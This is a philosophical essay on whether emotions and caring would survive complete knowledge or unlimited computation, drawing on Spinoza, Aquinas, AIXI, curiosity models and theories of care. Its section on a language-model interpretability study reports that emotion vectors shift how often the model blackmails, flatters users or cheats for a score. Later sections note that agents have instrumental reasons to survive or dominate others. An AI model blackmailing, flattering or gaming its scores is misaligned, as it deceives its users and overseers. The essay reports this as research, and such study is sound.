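Both views explain how fear can be mistaken, which Simon's interrupt does not. Fear of smoke from a farmer's bonfire is mistaken because the smoke isn't dangerous. But an interrupt that stopped the car for that smoke might still be working perfectly, since a good alarm has to allow some false alarms. How well an interrupt works depends on the consequences of stopping and of not stopping, whereas fear is fitting or not depending on the danger. Simplification helps explain why people misjudge whether fear is fitting, but it doesn't seem to be part of what fear is.

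### Emotion concepts in a language model

A language model faces no physical danger, but it learns from a vast amount of writing by people who do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for traces of human emotion in one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This left a "vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity whose strength they could measure when the model processed other text.

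The emotion vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The strength of the vectors changed as the dose changed.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them, with a correlation of 0.71. For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

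To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, the researchers added them while the model read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 212-point lead is expected to score about 77 per cent. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence how often the model uses blackmail, flatters users or cheats to get a high score on a task.

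The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything. The patterns also differ from the woman's fear in the car, which lasts until the danger is over. An emotion vector mostly reflects the emotion relevant at that point in the text. The researchers found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can retrieve information from earlier text.

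Zare (2026) also objects, in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, that human writing already contains the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, so a model that compresses it may inherit their structure without having any emotions of its own. Changing the model's behaviour by adding a vector doesn't show that the model has emotions, because it uses those same patterns to predict text. For example, when a user writes that someone is breaking into their flat, the "afraid" vector may only represent the user's fear.

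One of Anthropic's results seems to go a little beyond that. The "loving" vector was active just before the model replied to each of twelve emotional messages, including angry and frightened ones, so the model was not merely echoing the user's mood. But people also write kind replies to frightened friends, and the model could have learned the pattern from them. According to Zare, better evidence would be structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances. For instance, a robot's low battery limits what it can do next whatever anyone writes about it, whereas a model can ignore or contradict a sentence that describes a low battery.

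The study is therefore strong evidence that emotion concepts affect a language model's behaviour, but only weak evidence that the model has emotions. Its relevance to humans is also uncertain. The commentary *how emotions affect llms*, from Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether emotional computation in a language model can teach us about brains.

### Origin or nature

Premise 5 requires emotion to depend on cognitive limits by its nature. Most of the functional accounts support only the claim that emotion originated because of those limits, and the value accounts support neither claim.

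| Account | Role of cognitive limits | Dependence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | An interrupt serves a mind that can do few things at once | Nature for the interrupt, origin for the arousal and feeling that follow |
| Sloman and Croucher | Limited agents with many motives need mechanisms that can produce emotions | Origin |
| De Sousa | Emotions pick out relevant facts when there are too many to check | Origin; neither, where emotions make facts matter |
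| Damasio | Bodily signals cut deliberation short | Origin |
| Barrett | Concepts summarise experience so that the brain can predict the body's needs | Origin; nature only if the summary must lose detail |
| Basic-emotion theories | Evolved programs give quick responses to common problems | Origin |
| Nussbaum and perceptual theories | None is essential | Neither |

Barrett's theory comes closer to premise 5 than most, because it makes concepts part of what an emotion is. But an unlimited mind could also have concepts. If it had a body, it might still have to prepare that body in advance, because blood takes time to move. A defender of premise 5 would have to add that an emotion concept must be an incomplete summary drawn from one creature's limited experience, which Barrett's account of people doesn't establish.

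The language model's emotion concepts are an example of a trait that has spread beyond its origin. The model acquired them from people, without having to escape from predators or burning cars. But it has many limits of its own, and may have only the concepts and not the emotions, so it isn't evidence that emotions would survive in a mind without limits.

The best argument that emotion depends on cognitive limits comes from Simon. Emotions take hold of attention as well as evaluating things, and it is hard to see how anything could take hold of attention that never runs out. A driver with unlimited attention would notice the smoke and still notice everything else just as well. If a state has to crowd out other thoughts to count as fear, she could not be afraid.

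But attention can be uneven without being scarce. Fear for her father could make the unlimited driver give him more weight than anything else in her plans and stop the car at once, while she remained fully aware of the exit and the time of the flight. She would lack the tunnel vision that frightened people often have, but people already differ in this respect. A paramedic who keeps a clear view of the whole road while getting her own father out of a burning car may be just as afraid for him as anyone else would be.

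## Which emotions would survive complete knowledge

A paramedic who pulls her father out of a burning car is afraid partly because she doesn't know whether he will live. If she knew he would be home by the weekend, she would have much less to fear. But she might still be furious with him for smoking next to a petrol can, and she would love him as much as before. Premise 5 may therefore be true of only some emotions.

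Whether an emotion would survive complete knowledge depends on what it requires. Some emotions are possible only about something the person didn't know beforehand, and some only while the person is still uncertain. Others require that something the person values can be harmed or lost, and this vulnerability is not a cognitive limit. The rest may require only that the person evaluates something as good or bad.

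An agent with complete knowledge would know every fact about the past, present and future, including how every coin toss will land. It would know far more than AIXI or the ideal Bayesian, which can calculate without limit but still have to find out what the world is like.

### Eight emotions

Surprise requires ignorance. If the woman's father turns up at her door, she is surprised because she thought he was in Spain. An all-knowing agent would have expected him. It might still be startled, as people often flinch at a balloon they are watching someone burst, but a flinch is a reflex. AIXI, by contrast, could easily meet an event it had given a very low probability.

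Hope requires uncertainty, so an all-knowing agent could wish for things but not hope for them. While the woman waits for her father's biopsy result, she hopes the lump is harmless. The lump is already either harmless or not, so her hope depends on her not knowing rather than on the future being open. If the news is bad, she can wish it were different, and she can hope the treatment will work because she doesn't yet know whether it will.

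Fear often involves uncertainty too, but a man who is sure that the dentist will hurt him at three o'clock can dread it all morning. Dread requires vulnerability, and certainty may even make the dread worse. An all-knowing agent could dread its father's death, but it would never fear something that wasn't going to happen.

Curiosity seems to require something unknown, though some theories of curiosity complicate this.

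Complete knowledge would prevent some kinds of regret but not all. If a woman misses her father's birthday dinner because of a crash on the motorway, she may regret not taking the train, as an all-knowing agent would have done. But a son who stole from his father knew what he was doing at the time, and may regret it once he cares more about his father than about the money. People can also regret what they gave up for a choice they still think was right. If a woman misses her father's funeral because her daughter needs an emergency operation that day, she may have no doubt that she belongs at the hospital and still regret missing the funeral. An all-knowing agent that could be in only one place at a time could have the same regret.

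Grief requires a loss. In *God and Emotion*, Mullins (2020) describes Sally, who learns from a nurse that she has lost her grandmother to dementia. Her grief is an evaluation of how much her grandmother was worth and how bad it is to lose her. More knowledge would not make this evaluation mistaken, and families who have known for months that someone is dying still grieve. Complete knowledge would remove the painful moments when a grieving person forgets that someone has gone, as when a widower lays the table for two. An all-knowing daughter might take comfort in working out exactly what her dead father would have said about her new job, but she would still have lost him.

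Joy and love seem to depend the least on ignorance. A father can know every note of his daughter's school concert from weeks of practice at home and still be delighted by it. Infatuation often depends on not knowing someone well, but many couples who have been married for forty years know each other's faults in detail and still love each other.

| Emotion | What it requires | Possible with complete knowledge? |
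|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Ignorance | No |
| Hope | Uncertainty, and wanting something | No |
| Fear | Vulnerability, and in many cases uncertainty | Only as dread of a known harm |
| Curiosity | Ignorance, and wanting to know | No |
| Regret | A negative evaluation of a past choice or its cost | Yes, except for mistakes due to ignorance |
| Grief | Vulnerability to losing someone valued | Yes |
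| Joy | Only an evaluation | Yes |
| Love | Only an evaluation | Yes, except where it depends on illusions |

"Yes" means only that an agent with complete knowledge could feel the emotion. An all-knowing agent that valued nothing, for example, would never grieve. Unlimited computation alone seems to rule out none of the eight emotions, because an agent that could calculate anything might still be ignorant, uncertain and easily hurt.

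### Spinoza on passions and understanding

The idea that emotions come from not understanding enough is old. In *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza divided emotions into passions, which happen to people, and active emotions, which come from their own understanding. He argues in Part III, Proposition 3, that the mind's activities arise only from adequate ideas, while its passions depend only on inadequate ones. An adequate idea is, roughly, a complete understanding of something, including its causes, and an inadequate idea is partial and confused.

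In Part V, Proposition 3 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that because a passion is a confused idea, it stops being a passion once the person who has it understands it clearly. This does not mean that the emotion itself has to disappear.

Some emotions do disappear, however. Spinoza defines hatred as pain accompanied by the idea of an external cause, so hatred ends when that idea does (Part V, Proposition 2). Suppose the woman's father snaps at her on the way to the airport, and she resents him for it. If she comes to see his outburst as the result of an engine failure twenty years ago, she may still be upset but no longer blame him. Spinoza also defines hope and fear as involving some doubt about how a thing will turn out, so they too depend on ignorance. Without the doubt, hope becomes confidence and fear becomes despair, which is close to dread.

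Yet Spinoza holds that joy can be active as well as passive (Part III, Proposition 58), and that the highest kind of knowledge produces an intellectual love of God (Part V, Proposition 32, Corollary). His God is the single infinite substance that he identifies with nature, not a person, so this love is joy in understanding how things follow from nature. Spinoza says that God has no passions (Part V, Proposition 17), but also that God loves himself with an infinite intellectual love (Part V, Proposition 35). Spinoza therefore supports premise 5 for passions but contradicts it for the joy and love that he thinks understanding can produce.

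In Spinoza's view, grief would not survive complete knowledge, because no active emotion is a form of sadness (Part III, Proposition 59). He observes that people mind a loss less once they see that nothing could have prevented it, and that nobody pities a baby for being unable to talk (Part V, Proposition 6, Note). This is partly right. Many bereaved people torment themselves with what they might have done, and learning that the illness was incurable can help them, but they usually go on grieving.

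His deeper reason is that sadness is a fall in a creature's power, and he thinks such a fall can only come from outside the creature. In his system, a mind that is acted on from outside has inadequate ideas, so vulnerability involves ignorance by definition. But a daughter who understands everything about her father's illness and cannot cure it is vulnerable without being ignorant. Her grief comes from a lack of power, which more knowledge would not give her.

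### Love without passion

Thomas Aquinas had reached a similar list four centuries earlier, for different reasons. In the *Summa Theologiae* (Part I, Question 20), he treats passions as movements of the sensory appetite that involve a change in the body, so God, who has no body, has no passions. But love and joy can also be acts of the will, and in that sense Aquinas thinks God really loves and rejoices. Aquinas's God feels no sorrow, because sorrow implies that something is wrong with the one who feels it, and God is perfect. This argument doesn't rely specifically on God knowing everything.

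Aquinas also thinks that people love things because they find them good, whereas God's love makes things good. The woman's love for her father responds to what he is like, and an all-knowing agent that was not a creator could presumably love him in the same way.

Christian thinkers hardly questioned God's inability to suffer, known as impassibility, until the Reformation. In 1900 the theologian Marshall Randles dismissed the growing opposition to it as a temporary reaction, but according to Mullins, that opposition became the new orthodoxy of twentieth-century theology. He also argues that the two sides disagree about which emotions God can have, and that people misdescribe the dispute when they say it is about whether God has any. He defines an emotion as an evaluation that feels positive or negative, and on that definition even an impassible God has some.

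Mullins traces the disagreement to two ideas of God's inner life. Defenders of impassibility hold that God's happiness makes him unable to suffer and that nothing outside him influences his love. Their opponents hold that God has maximal empathy, or what Zagzebski calls omnisubjectivity, a perfect grasp of every creature's experience. If God grasps a grieving woman's experience perfectly, they argue, he can suffer too, and his love responds to his creatures' worth. Critics reply that such emotions would be too unstable for sound moral judgement. In *Divine Passibility*, Scrutton (2013) thinks that the whole debate has suffered from the assumption that emotion and reason are opposed.

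People on both sides of the debate over whether God grieves believe that God is all-knowing, so complete knowledge can't be what settles the question. Defenders of omnisubjectivity even see knowing more as a reason for suffering more. However, the debate offers no evidence about what an all-knowing mind would feel. If an emotion must involve a change in the body, a God without a body has no emotions.

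### Happiness and prediction errors

Joy might fade with complete knowledge, even though the table lists it as requiring only an evaluation. People often enjoy things more when they didn't expect them, and someone who knew everything would never find anything better than expected. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how much of people's happiness depends on expectations.

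Researchers gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while they made 150 choices. Each choice was between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, such as a larger gain or nothing. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. They finished with £28.51 on average but were no happier than at the start. Their average rating went from 60 to 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, a difference that could easily be chance.

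The equation that best accounted for the ratings was:

$$\text{Happiness}(t)=w_0+w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}CR_j+w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}EV_j+w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}RPE_j$$

Here $t$ is the number of the latest choice and $w_0$ is the person's baseline. $CR_j$ is the certain reward, if the person took it on choice $j$. If they gambled instead, $EV_j$ is the gamble's expected value, or average payout, and $RPE_j$ is the reward prediction error, the actual payout minus that average. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ show how strongly each quantity affects happiness. The forgetting factor $\gamma$, which was 0.61 on average, makes older events count for less. A pound won five choices ago has 0.61<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent, of the effect of a pound just won.

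A gamble that pays either £2 or nothing with equal probability has an expected value of £1. Winning gives a prediction error of plus £1 and immediately raises happiness by $w_2+w_3$, while losing gives an error of minus £1 and changes happiness by $w_2-w_3$. All three weights were positive on average, and $w_3$ was larger than $w_2$, so losing makes people less happy even though it takes no money from them.

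The equation accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, and in a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players. In one laboratory experiment they hid the results of half the gambles. People were still happier after choosing a gamble with a good average payout, even if they never found out whether they had won.

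Suppose an agent knows how every gamble will turn out. It expects £2 from a winning gamble and gets £2, so its prediction error is zero and its happiness rises by $2w_2$. A losing gamble adds nothing. Over one win and one loss, the agent gains $2w_2$. A person gains the same total, because their two prediction errors cancel out. According to the equation, foresight would remove the highs and lows of gambling without making the agent less happy on average.

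The certain-reward term would also remain. If the agent received a certain £1 on every choice, the sum in that term would approach 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6. Its happiness would settle about $2.6w_1$ above its baseline, even though nothing surprised it.

There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The weights come from people who lacked perfect foresight and were often surprised. Even the certain rewards were partly surprising, because participants didn't know which offer would appear next. An offer of a certain £3 is good news to someone who expected less. The positive value of $w_1$ may partly reflect that news, so it could shrink or vanish for an agent that always knew which offers were coming.

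*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) gives a further reason for doubt. In its task, people had to learn how likely each option was to pay, and the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Their happiness followed their errors in predicting the probability, which helped them learn, rather than their errors in predicting the size of the reward. An all-knowing agent would have nothing to learn. If people's happiness depends heavily on learning, the foresight calculation may leave out much of what makes them happy.

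The original equation has held up fairly well as a description of people. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), an independent replication, mostly confirmed it. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* added a term for gradual drift in mood and accounted for 64 to 69 per cent of the variation in three groups, and 47 per cent in a clinical group. But asking people to rate their mood on a slider as they receive small prizes measures mood from minute to minute, and can't show whether a father's delight in his daughter's concert depends on surprise.

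### Curiosity as compression progress

A link between happiness and learning would be especially awkward for an agent with nothing left to learn. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, makes a similar link for curiosity. He argues that something interests an observer while the observer is learning to describe it more briefly. The reward for this learning is the number of bits saved:

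$$r=C(p_{\text{old}},h)-C(p_{\text{new}},h)$$

Here $h$ is the record of everything the learner has seen and done, and $C$ is the number of bits needed to store it, first with the old compression method and then with the new one. Suppose the record takes 900 bits. If the learner finds a pattern that shortens the record to 600 bits, it earns a reward of 300. If it then finds a smaller pattern that shortens the record to 550, it earns another 50. Once no shorter description exists, it can earn nothing more from that record.

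In Schmidhuber's theory, a dark room is boring because it is so predictable that there is soon nothing left to compress, and a screen of random dots is boring because it has no pattern to find. A new piece of music can be interesting because the listener gradually works out its patterns. Beauty is separate from interest in this theory, and depends on how short the listener's description of the music already is. A familiar tune can therefore remain beautiful after it has stopped being interesting.

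An ideal compressor would immediately find the shortest description of any record. Its method could never improve, so it would never earn this reward, even for records it had not seen before. If Schmidhuber is right about what curiosity is, unlimited computation would end curiosity even in an agent still ignorant of most of the world. That would be an exception to the claim that unlimited computation alone rules out none of the eight emotions. Schmidhuber describes his observer as "computationally limited" and recommends building curiosity into artificial agents partly because it saves computation.

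Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that an agent could earn a reward for compression progress without learning anything worth knowing. It could have a helper encrypt a long string of zeros so that it looked random, and then reveal the key. The agent's record of the string would suddenly become very short, and the reward would be large. This suggests that compression progress is at best part of what curious people want. The trick would not work on an agent with unlimited computation, which could break the code without the key.

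### Agents that seek knowledge

Another definition of curiosity rewards an agent for learning about the world instead of for improving its method. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed an ideal agent whose only goal is to gather as much information about its unknown environment as possible. Like AIXI, it considers every computable environment and has unlimited computation. *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of such agents, presents them as attempts to describe rational behaviour "if computation weren't an issue".

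The agent measures information by how far an observation changes its probabilities. If it gives hypothesis $i$ a probability of $p_i$ before the observation and $p'_i$ afterwards, it gains:

$$\sum_i p'_i\log_2\frac{p'_i}{p_i}\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose the agent faces the two levers from the AIXI example. It gives a probability of 80 per cent to the shorter program, in which the left lever gives the reward, and 20 per cent to the longer one. Pulling the left lever will show which program is correct. If the lever gives the reward, as the agent expects, the agent gains 0.32 bits of information. If it doesn't, the agent gains 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.72 bits, so the agent has a reason to pull a lever even if it doesn't care about the reward. After one pull it knows the answer and has no reason to pull again, whereas AIXI would keep pulling the lever that gives the reward.

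A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't count noise as information, so a screen of random dots would not distract it for long. It also learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that these agents learn their environment perfectly in the long run, although no computer could run one exactly.

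This agent shows that even a thinker with unlimited computation can have a reason to investigate. It keeps exploring because it lacks information, and it can't work out which lever gives a reward by computation alone. An agent that knew everything from the start would never gain any information, so the table's "no" for curiosity stands. It is less clear whether the knowledge-seeking agent is curious or only behaves as if it were. Like curious people, it values knowledge for its own sake, but the mathematics doesn't imply that it enjoys finding things out.

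### Investigating without curiosity

An agent can seek knowledge without valuing it for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an artificial superintelligence could get the practical benefits of curiosity by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it could expect to do if it knew more. Suppose an agent that wants only reward has one pull left on the two levers. It would choose the left one, with an expected reward of 0.8. If it could first find out which lever pays, it would be certain to get 1, so the information is worth 0.2. With no pulls left, the information would be worth nothing to this agent, but a knowledge-seeking agent would still want it.

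One objection is that people often discover useful things by looking into something for no particular reason. Someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity might find buried treasure they had no way to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could learn from such cases that information is often useful in unforeseen ways. Without feeling any wonder, it could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking in the bathroom, but digging up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort.

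They also argue that an agent without curiosity would have no reason to give itself the feeling. They compare this to taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get into cars, and the pill would not help them do that. It might even leave them in the street, opening and closing the door.

These arguments are persuasive about whether curiosity is useful, but they don't show that a mind without limits could not feel it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an artificial mind with a basic drive towards curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. Efficiency matters less to an agent with unlimited computation, although a curious one might still spend time on useless puzzles.

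Their other main example even gives a curious agent a reason to stay curious. They imagine a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It refuses to adopt happiness as a goal because it foresees that it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an agent that valued the pleasure of finding things out would refuse to replace that pleasure with a calculation that felt like nothing. It might replace a simple urge to explore if it didn't value the urge. But a woman who loves hearing about her father's childhood would hardly want to lose that pleasure just because she could learn the facts without it.

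## Whether caring comes from limits, vulnerability or goals

The woman likes hearing about her father's childhood mainly because it is his. Stories about a stranger's childhood would soon bore her. She cares about her father in the sense that she is invested in how he fares, which is more than preferring some outcomes for him to others. An all-knowing agent could grieve for him only if it could be invested in him too.

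Writers have traced caring to cognitive limits, to the vulnerability of living things, and simply to having goals. Premise 5 is true only if caring depends on cognitive limits. A mind that knew everything might still be vulnerable and have goals, so on the other two accounts it might still care.

### Small worlds and large ones

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage described a cook finishing an omelette, with five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so there are six possible results, which are easy to compare. Savage used the term "small world" for a setting like this, where someone can list in advance every possibility that matters to the decision. He thought it would be ridiculous to try to plan a whole life this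 way.

An actual kitchen is part of what later writers call a large world, where nobody has a complete list of the possibilities. The guest may be allergic to eggs, or a child may be reaching for the pan. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that every organism is a limited being in a large world, and that before it can solve a problem, it has to turn that world into a small one by picking out what matters. They call this relevance realization, a term from earlier work by one of them, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke.

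Rules of thumb don't pick out what is relevant. A cook who follows the rule "check doubtful eggs in a saucer" must already have noticed that the egg, not the child, needs checking. A systematic search for the relevant features doesn't help either, because deciding where to search is another question about relevance. Relevant things also don't share a property that a mind could look for. Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance to evolutionary fitness. Thick fur makes a fox fitter in the Arctic but not in the Sahara, and no trait makes an animal fit everywhere.

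Vervaeke proposes that minds continually adjust the balance between opposed strategies. Suppose the woman is looking for her father at a crowded garden party. She could concentrate on finding him, or give some of her attention to the toddler near the pond. Neither strategy is right all evening, so she shifts the balance as things change. Other such trade-offs are between exploring and using what one already knows, and between efficiency and resilience.

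Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm could fully capture this process, because an algorithm works only within a small world that its programmer has defined. This is the most disputable part of their case, because although they give good reasons to think that no list drawn up in advance will cover every situation, an algorithm might revise its list as it learns. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) shares much of their outlook but thinks that language models have absorbed a working sense of what is relevant from human writing.

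An unlimited agent has much less of a problem, because it doesn't need to ignore some things in order to notice others. AIXI starts with a list of every computable course of events, so its world is small in Savage's sense even though the list is infinite. An all-knowing agent's world is smaller still, since only one possibility is left.

But Jaeger and colleagues also say that relevance depends on goals. A creature that wanted nothing could not find anything relevant, however well it sorted its surroundings. The pond matters because the woman wants the toddler to be safe, and it would matter just as much if she could watch the whole garden at once. As with de Sousa's account of emotion, limits explain why she has to be selective, but not why she cares what happens to the child.

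### Creatures that have to keep themselves going

Jaeger and colleagues explain where goals come from by appealing to fragility and mortality. They cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that living things, unlike stones, have to work to keep existing. A stone left in a box will still be there in a year, but a mouse will die within days because it keeps its form only by constantly taking in matter and getting rid of it. Food is therefore good for the mouse and poison is bad. For Jaeger and colleagues, this gives every organism a minimal standard of right action, which is to do what keeps it alive. A candle flame also has to consume something to last, but they don't count it as an agent because it doesn't make its own parts.

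Heylighen explains how such a standard becomes a set of preferences. An animal that dies of a poison can't learn to avoid it. Natural selection has instead given animals internal stand-ins for selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes them spit out a poisonous berry before it kills them. People have an enormous number of these stand-ins and are unaware of most of them. Heylighen thinks language models lack them. A model has preferences from training, but nothing a user types can help or threaten its survival as the berry threatens the animal's, so he sees no reason to think anything feels good or bad to it.

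In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) describe similar ideas in machine-learning terms. Their agent is part of the environment it acts on, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the process by which it chooses. It is mortal if there are "terminal states", which it cannot leave whatever it does, and it drifts towards them unless it uses energy to stay away. Its vulnerability is how much changes in its own parts increase the chance of reaching a terminal state.

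Such an agent has a reason to keep its options open. Researchers measure those options with a quantity called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. If chance plays no part, a robot that can reach any of four places has an empowerment of log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. If a broken wheel leaves it only two places, it has 1 bit. If its battery dies, every command has the same result and its empowerment is zero.

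Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that caring comes from this predicament. Because its time is limited, the agent has to do some things now rather than later, so those things take priority. It might then come to care for others because they can outlast it, so helping them extends what it is trying to preserve.

They present this as a research programme and report no experiments. They also admit that one agent can increase its own empowerment by forcing another to serve it, so vulnerability may lead an agent to dominate others as easily as to help them. Even when it leads to help, the motive may be wrong. A man who looked after his daughter only because she would outlive him and carry something of him into the future would seem to care mostly about himself.

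The philosopher Martin Hägglund argues in *This Life* (2019) that people can care about something only if they believe it could be lost. Augustine, grieving for a friend, had concluded that the safe course was to love people in God, who cannot be lost. Hägglund thinks that love with nothing to lose would not be care. His condition concerns the thing someone cares about as well as the person who cares.

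### An all-knowing animal and an immortal mother

Real creatures have both cognitive limits and bodies that can fail, so we can't learn by observing them whether caring depends on the limits or the vulnerability. Considering two imaginary beings can help separate these possibilities.

The first example is an all-knowing animal that needs water every three days. It knows where every spring is and when each will run dry. It also knows that a rockfall it can't escape will kill it in eleven years, and when it will lose its companions. The animal has no cognitive limits, but it meets all of Jonas's conditions because it has to keep drinking to stay alive. If caring comes from vulnerability, this animal could care, so premise 5 gets no support.

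An animal that already knows it will find water today still needs the water, just as a diabetic who is certain she will take her insulin tonight still needs the insulin. A defender might object that nothing is really at risk for the animal, but it will find water only because it is going to walk to the spring.

The other being is Demeter, the Greek goddess of the harvest. In the *Homeric Hymn to Demeter*, Hades carries off her daughter Persephone, and Demeter searches for nine days before the sun god tells her what happened. Later she stops the crops from growing until she can see her daughter again. Demeter's knowledge is limited, but neither she nor Persephone can die. If all motivation came from the need to stay alive, Demeter would have no reason to search. Hägglund's account can better explain her search, because she can lose her daughter's company even though her daughter is immortal.

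Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the Greeks gave their gods the motives of mortals, so Demeter is a human mother except that she can't die. That is a fair point about where her character comes from, but it doesn't show that immortality makes her search unintelligible. Generations of readers seem to have followed the story without difficulty. The biology of mice and bacteria is good evidence about how creatures came to want things, but much weaker evidence about what wanting requires. The evidence about emotions and cognitive limits has the same weakness.

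Hägglund's condition has exceptions too. The woman may care whether her grandfather, who died in a war before she was born, was in pain at the end. Nothing can happen to him now, and she can't lose him because she never knew him. Hägglund could say that she cares about a life that was fragile while it lasted. But then caring requires only that things could have gone badly for someone at some time, and an all-knowing agent could believe that too. The possibility of loss seems to explain why caring is often urgent better than it explains why anyone cares at all.

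### Wanting and thinking

Demeter's desire to have her daughter back may be enough to explain her search. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason shows people how to get what they want but doesn't make them want it. He held that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger without making any mistake in reasoning.

Bostrom (2012) makes a related claim about artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it has for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

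Hume's view supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if Hume was wrong, and a person who fully understood that cruelty is wrong would be bound to avoid it, an agent could be excellent at planning and lack that kind of understanding. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to act on it.

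Bostrom's main qualification is that a very simple system might be unable to have complicated goals, because it could not store them or connect them with what it does. This is almost the reverse of premise 5, since it means that removing cognitive limits makes more goals possible.

The thesis also reverses Jonas's order of explanation. Jonas held that an organism has goals because it has to survive. Bostrom points out that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to survive. An agent that wants to count sand, for example, has to keep existing to do so. Jaeger and colleagues would say that a programmer gave the sand-counter its goal, whereas an organism's goals are its own. But people don't choose their starting goals either, since most of them come from evolution and their parents.

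Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis for systems such as language models. He argues that any realistic goal depends on a huge number of interacting conditions, and that no physical computer could work through all the combinations. He concludes that intelligence separated from values would be overwhelmed, because it could not tell what was worth considering. This is a reasonable argument that a finite mind needs a good sense of relevance. It gives weaker support to claims about which goals such a mind can have, since a mind that only wanted to count grains of sand could develop a good sense of what is relevant to counting them. The argument also depends on limited computation, so it does not apply to a mind without that limit.

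AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation, shows that what an agent wants can be independent of how well it thinks. Its formula is the same whether the environment rewards it for curing diseases or for spreading them, and it pursues whichever is rewarded. If having a goal is enough for caring, AIXI cares and premise 5 is false. But AIXI may have only a preference, without caring whether it is satisfied.

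### Whether AIXI cares about anything

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that philosophers relied too heavily on the idea of desire, which he called "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp" (quoted in a review of his book *The Reasons of Love*). In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) starts from the human ability to step back from one's own desires and take sides among them. Suppose a man who adores his son has a sudden urge to kill him. The urge is real, but it horrifies him and he rejects it. According to Frankfurt, it gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. For Frankfurt, caring is a matter of the will because what people care about depends on which desires they accept as their own, even if they never chose to have those desires.

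Frankfurt contrasts this with an insect dodging his hand. The insect behaves intelligently, adjusting its path to each new swipe, but it has no attitude toward its own wish to get away. AIXI resembles the insect, though it plans far better. If its reward went up whenever it hurt someone, nothing in its formula would let it disown that reward the way the father disowns his urge. On Frankfurt's account, then, AIXI does not care about anything.

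AIXI fails Frankfurt's standard because Hutter defined it without any attitude to its own desires, not because its computation is unlimited. A different agent could have both unlimited computation and opinions about its own desires, and it might meet the standard better than people do because it would never be unsure what it wanted. AIXI is also a poor test of whether caring requires vulnerability, because its formula stands outside the environment, which can withhold rewards but can't damage the process that chooses. Since AIXI lacks cognitive limits, a vulnerable body and any attitude to its own desires, its failure to care can't show which of these matters.

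In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm argues that Frankfurt has confused caring with willing. He describes Martin, an executive devoted to his career, who misses his son's school play and his daughter's football matches. Martin sees that his family life is slipping away and is disturbed that he feels no great loss. He resolves to care more and can make himself come home early, but for now being with his children is a chore. He has the will he wants but still doesn't care in the way he wants to.

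Helm adds other cases in which what people care about differs from what they endorse or choose. Someone may wholeheartedly approve of their own desire to help the victims of a distant famine, yet not really care about them. A rejected parent may wish to stop caring about a child but still care just as much. Other people grow into a role and come to take great pride in it without ever deciding to.

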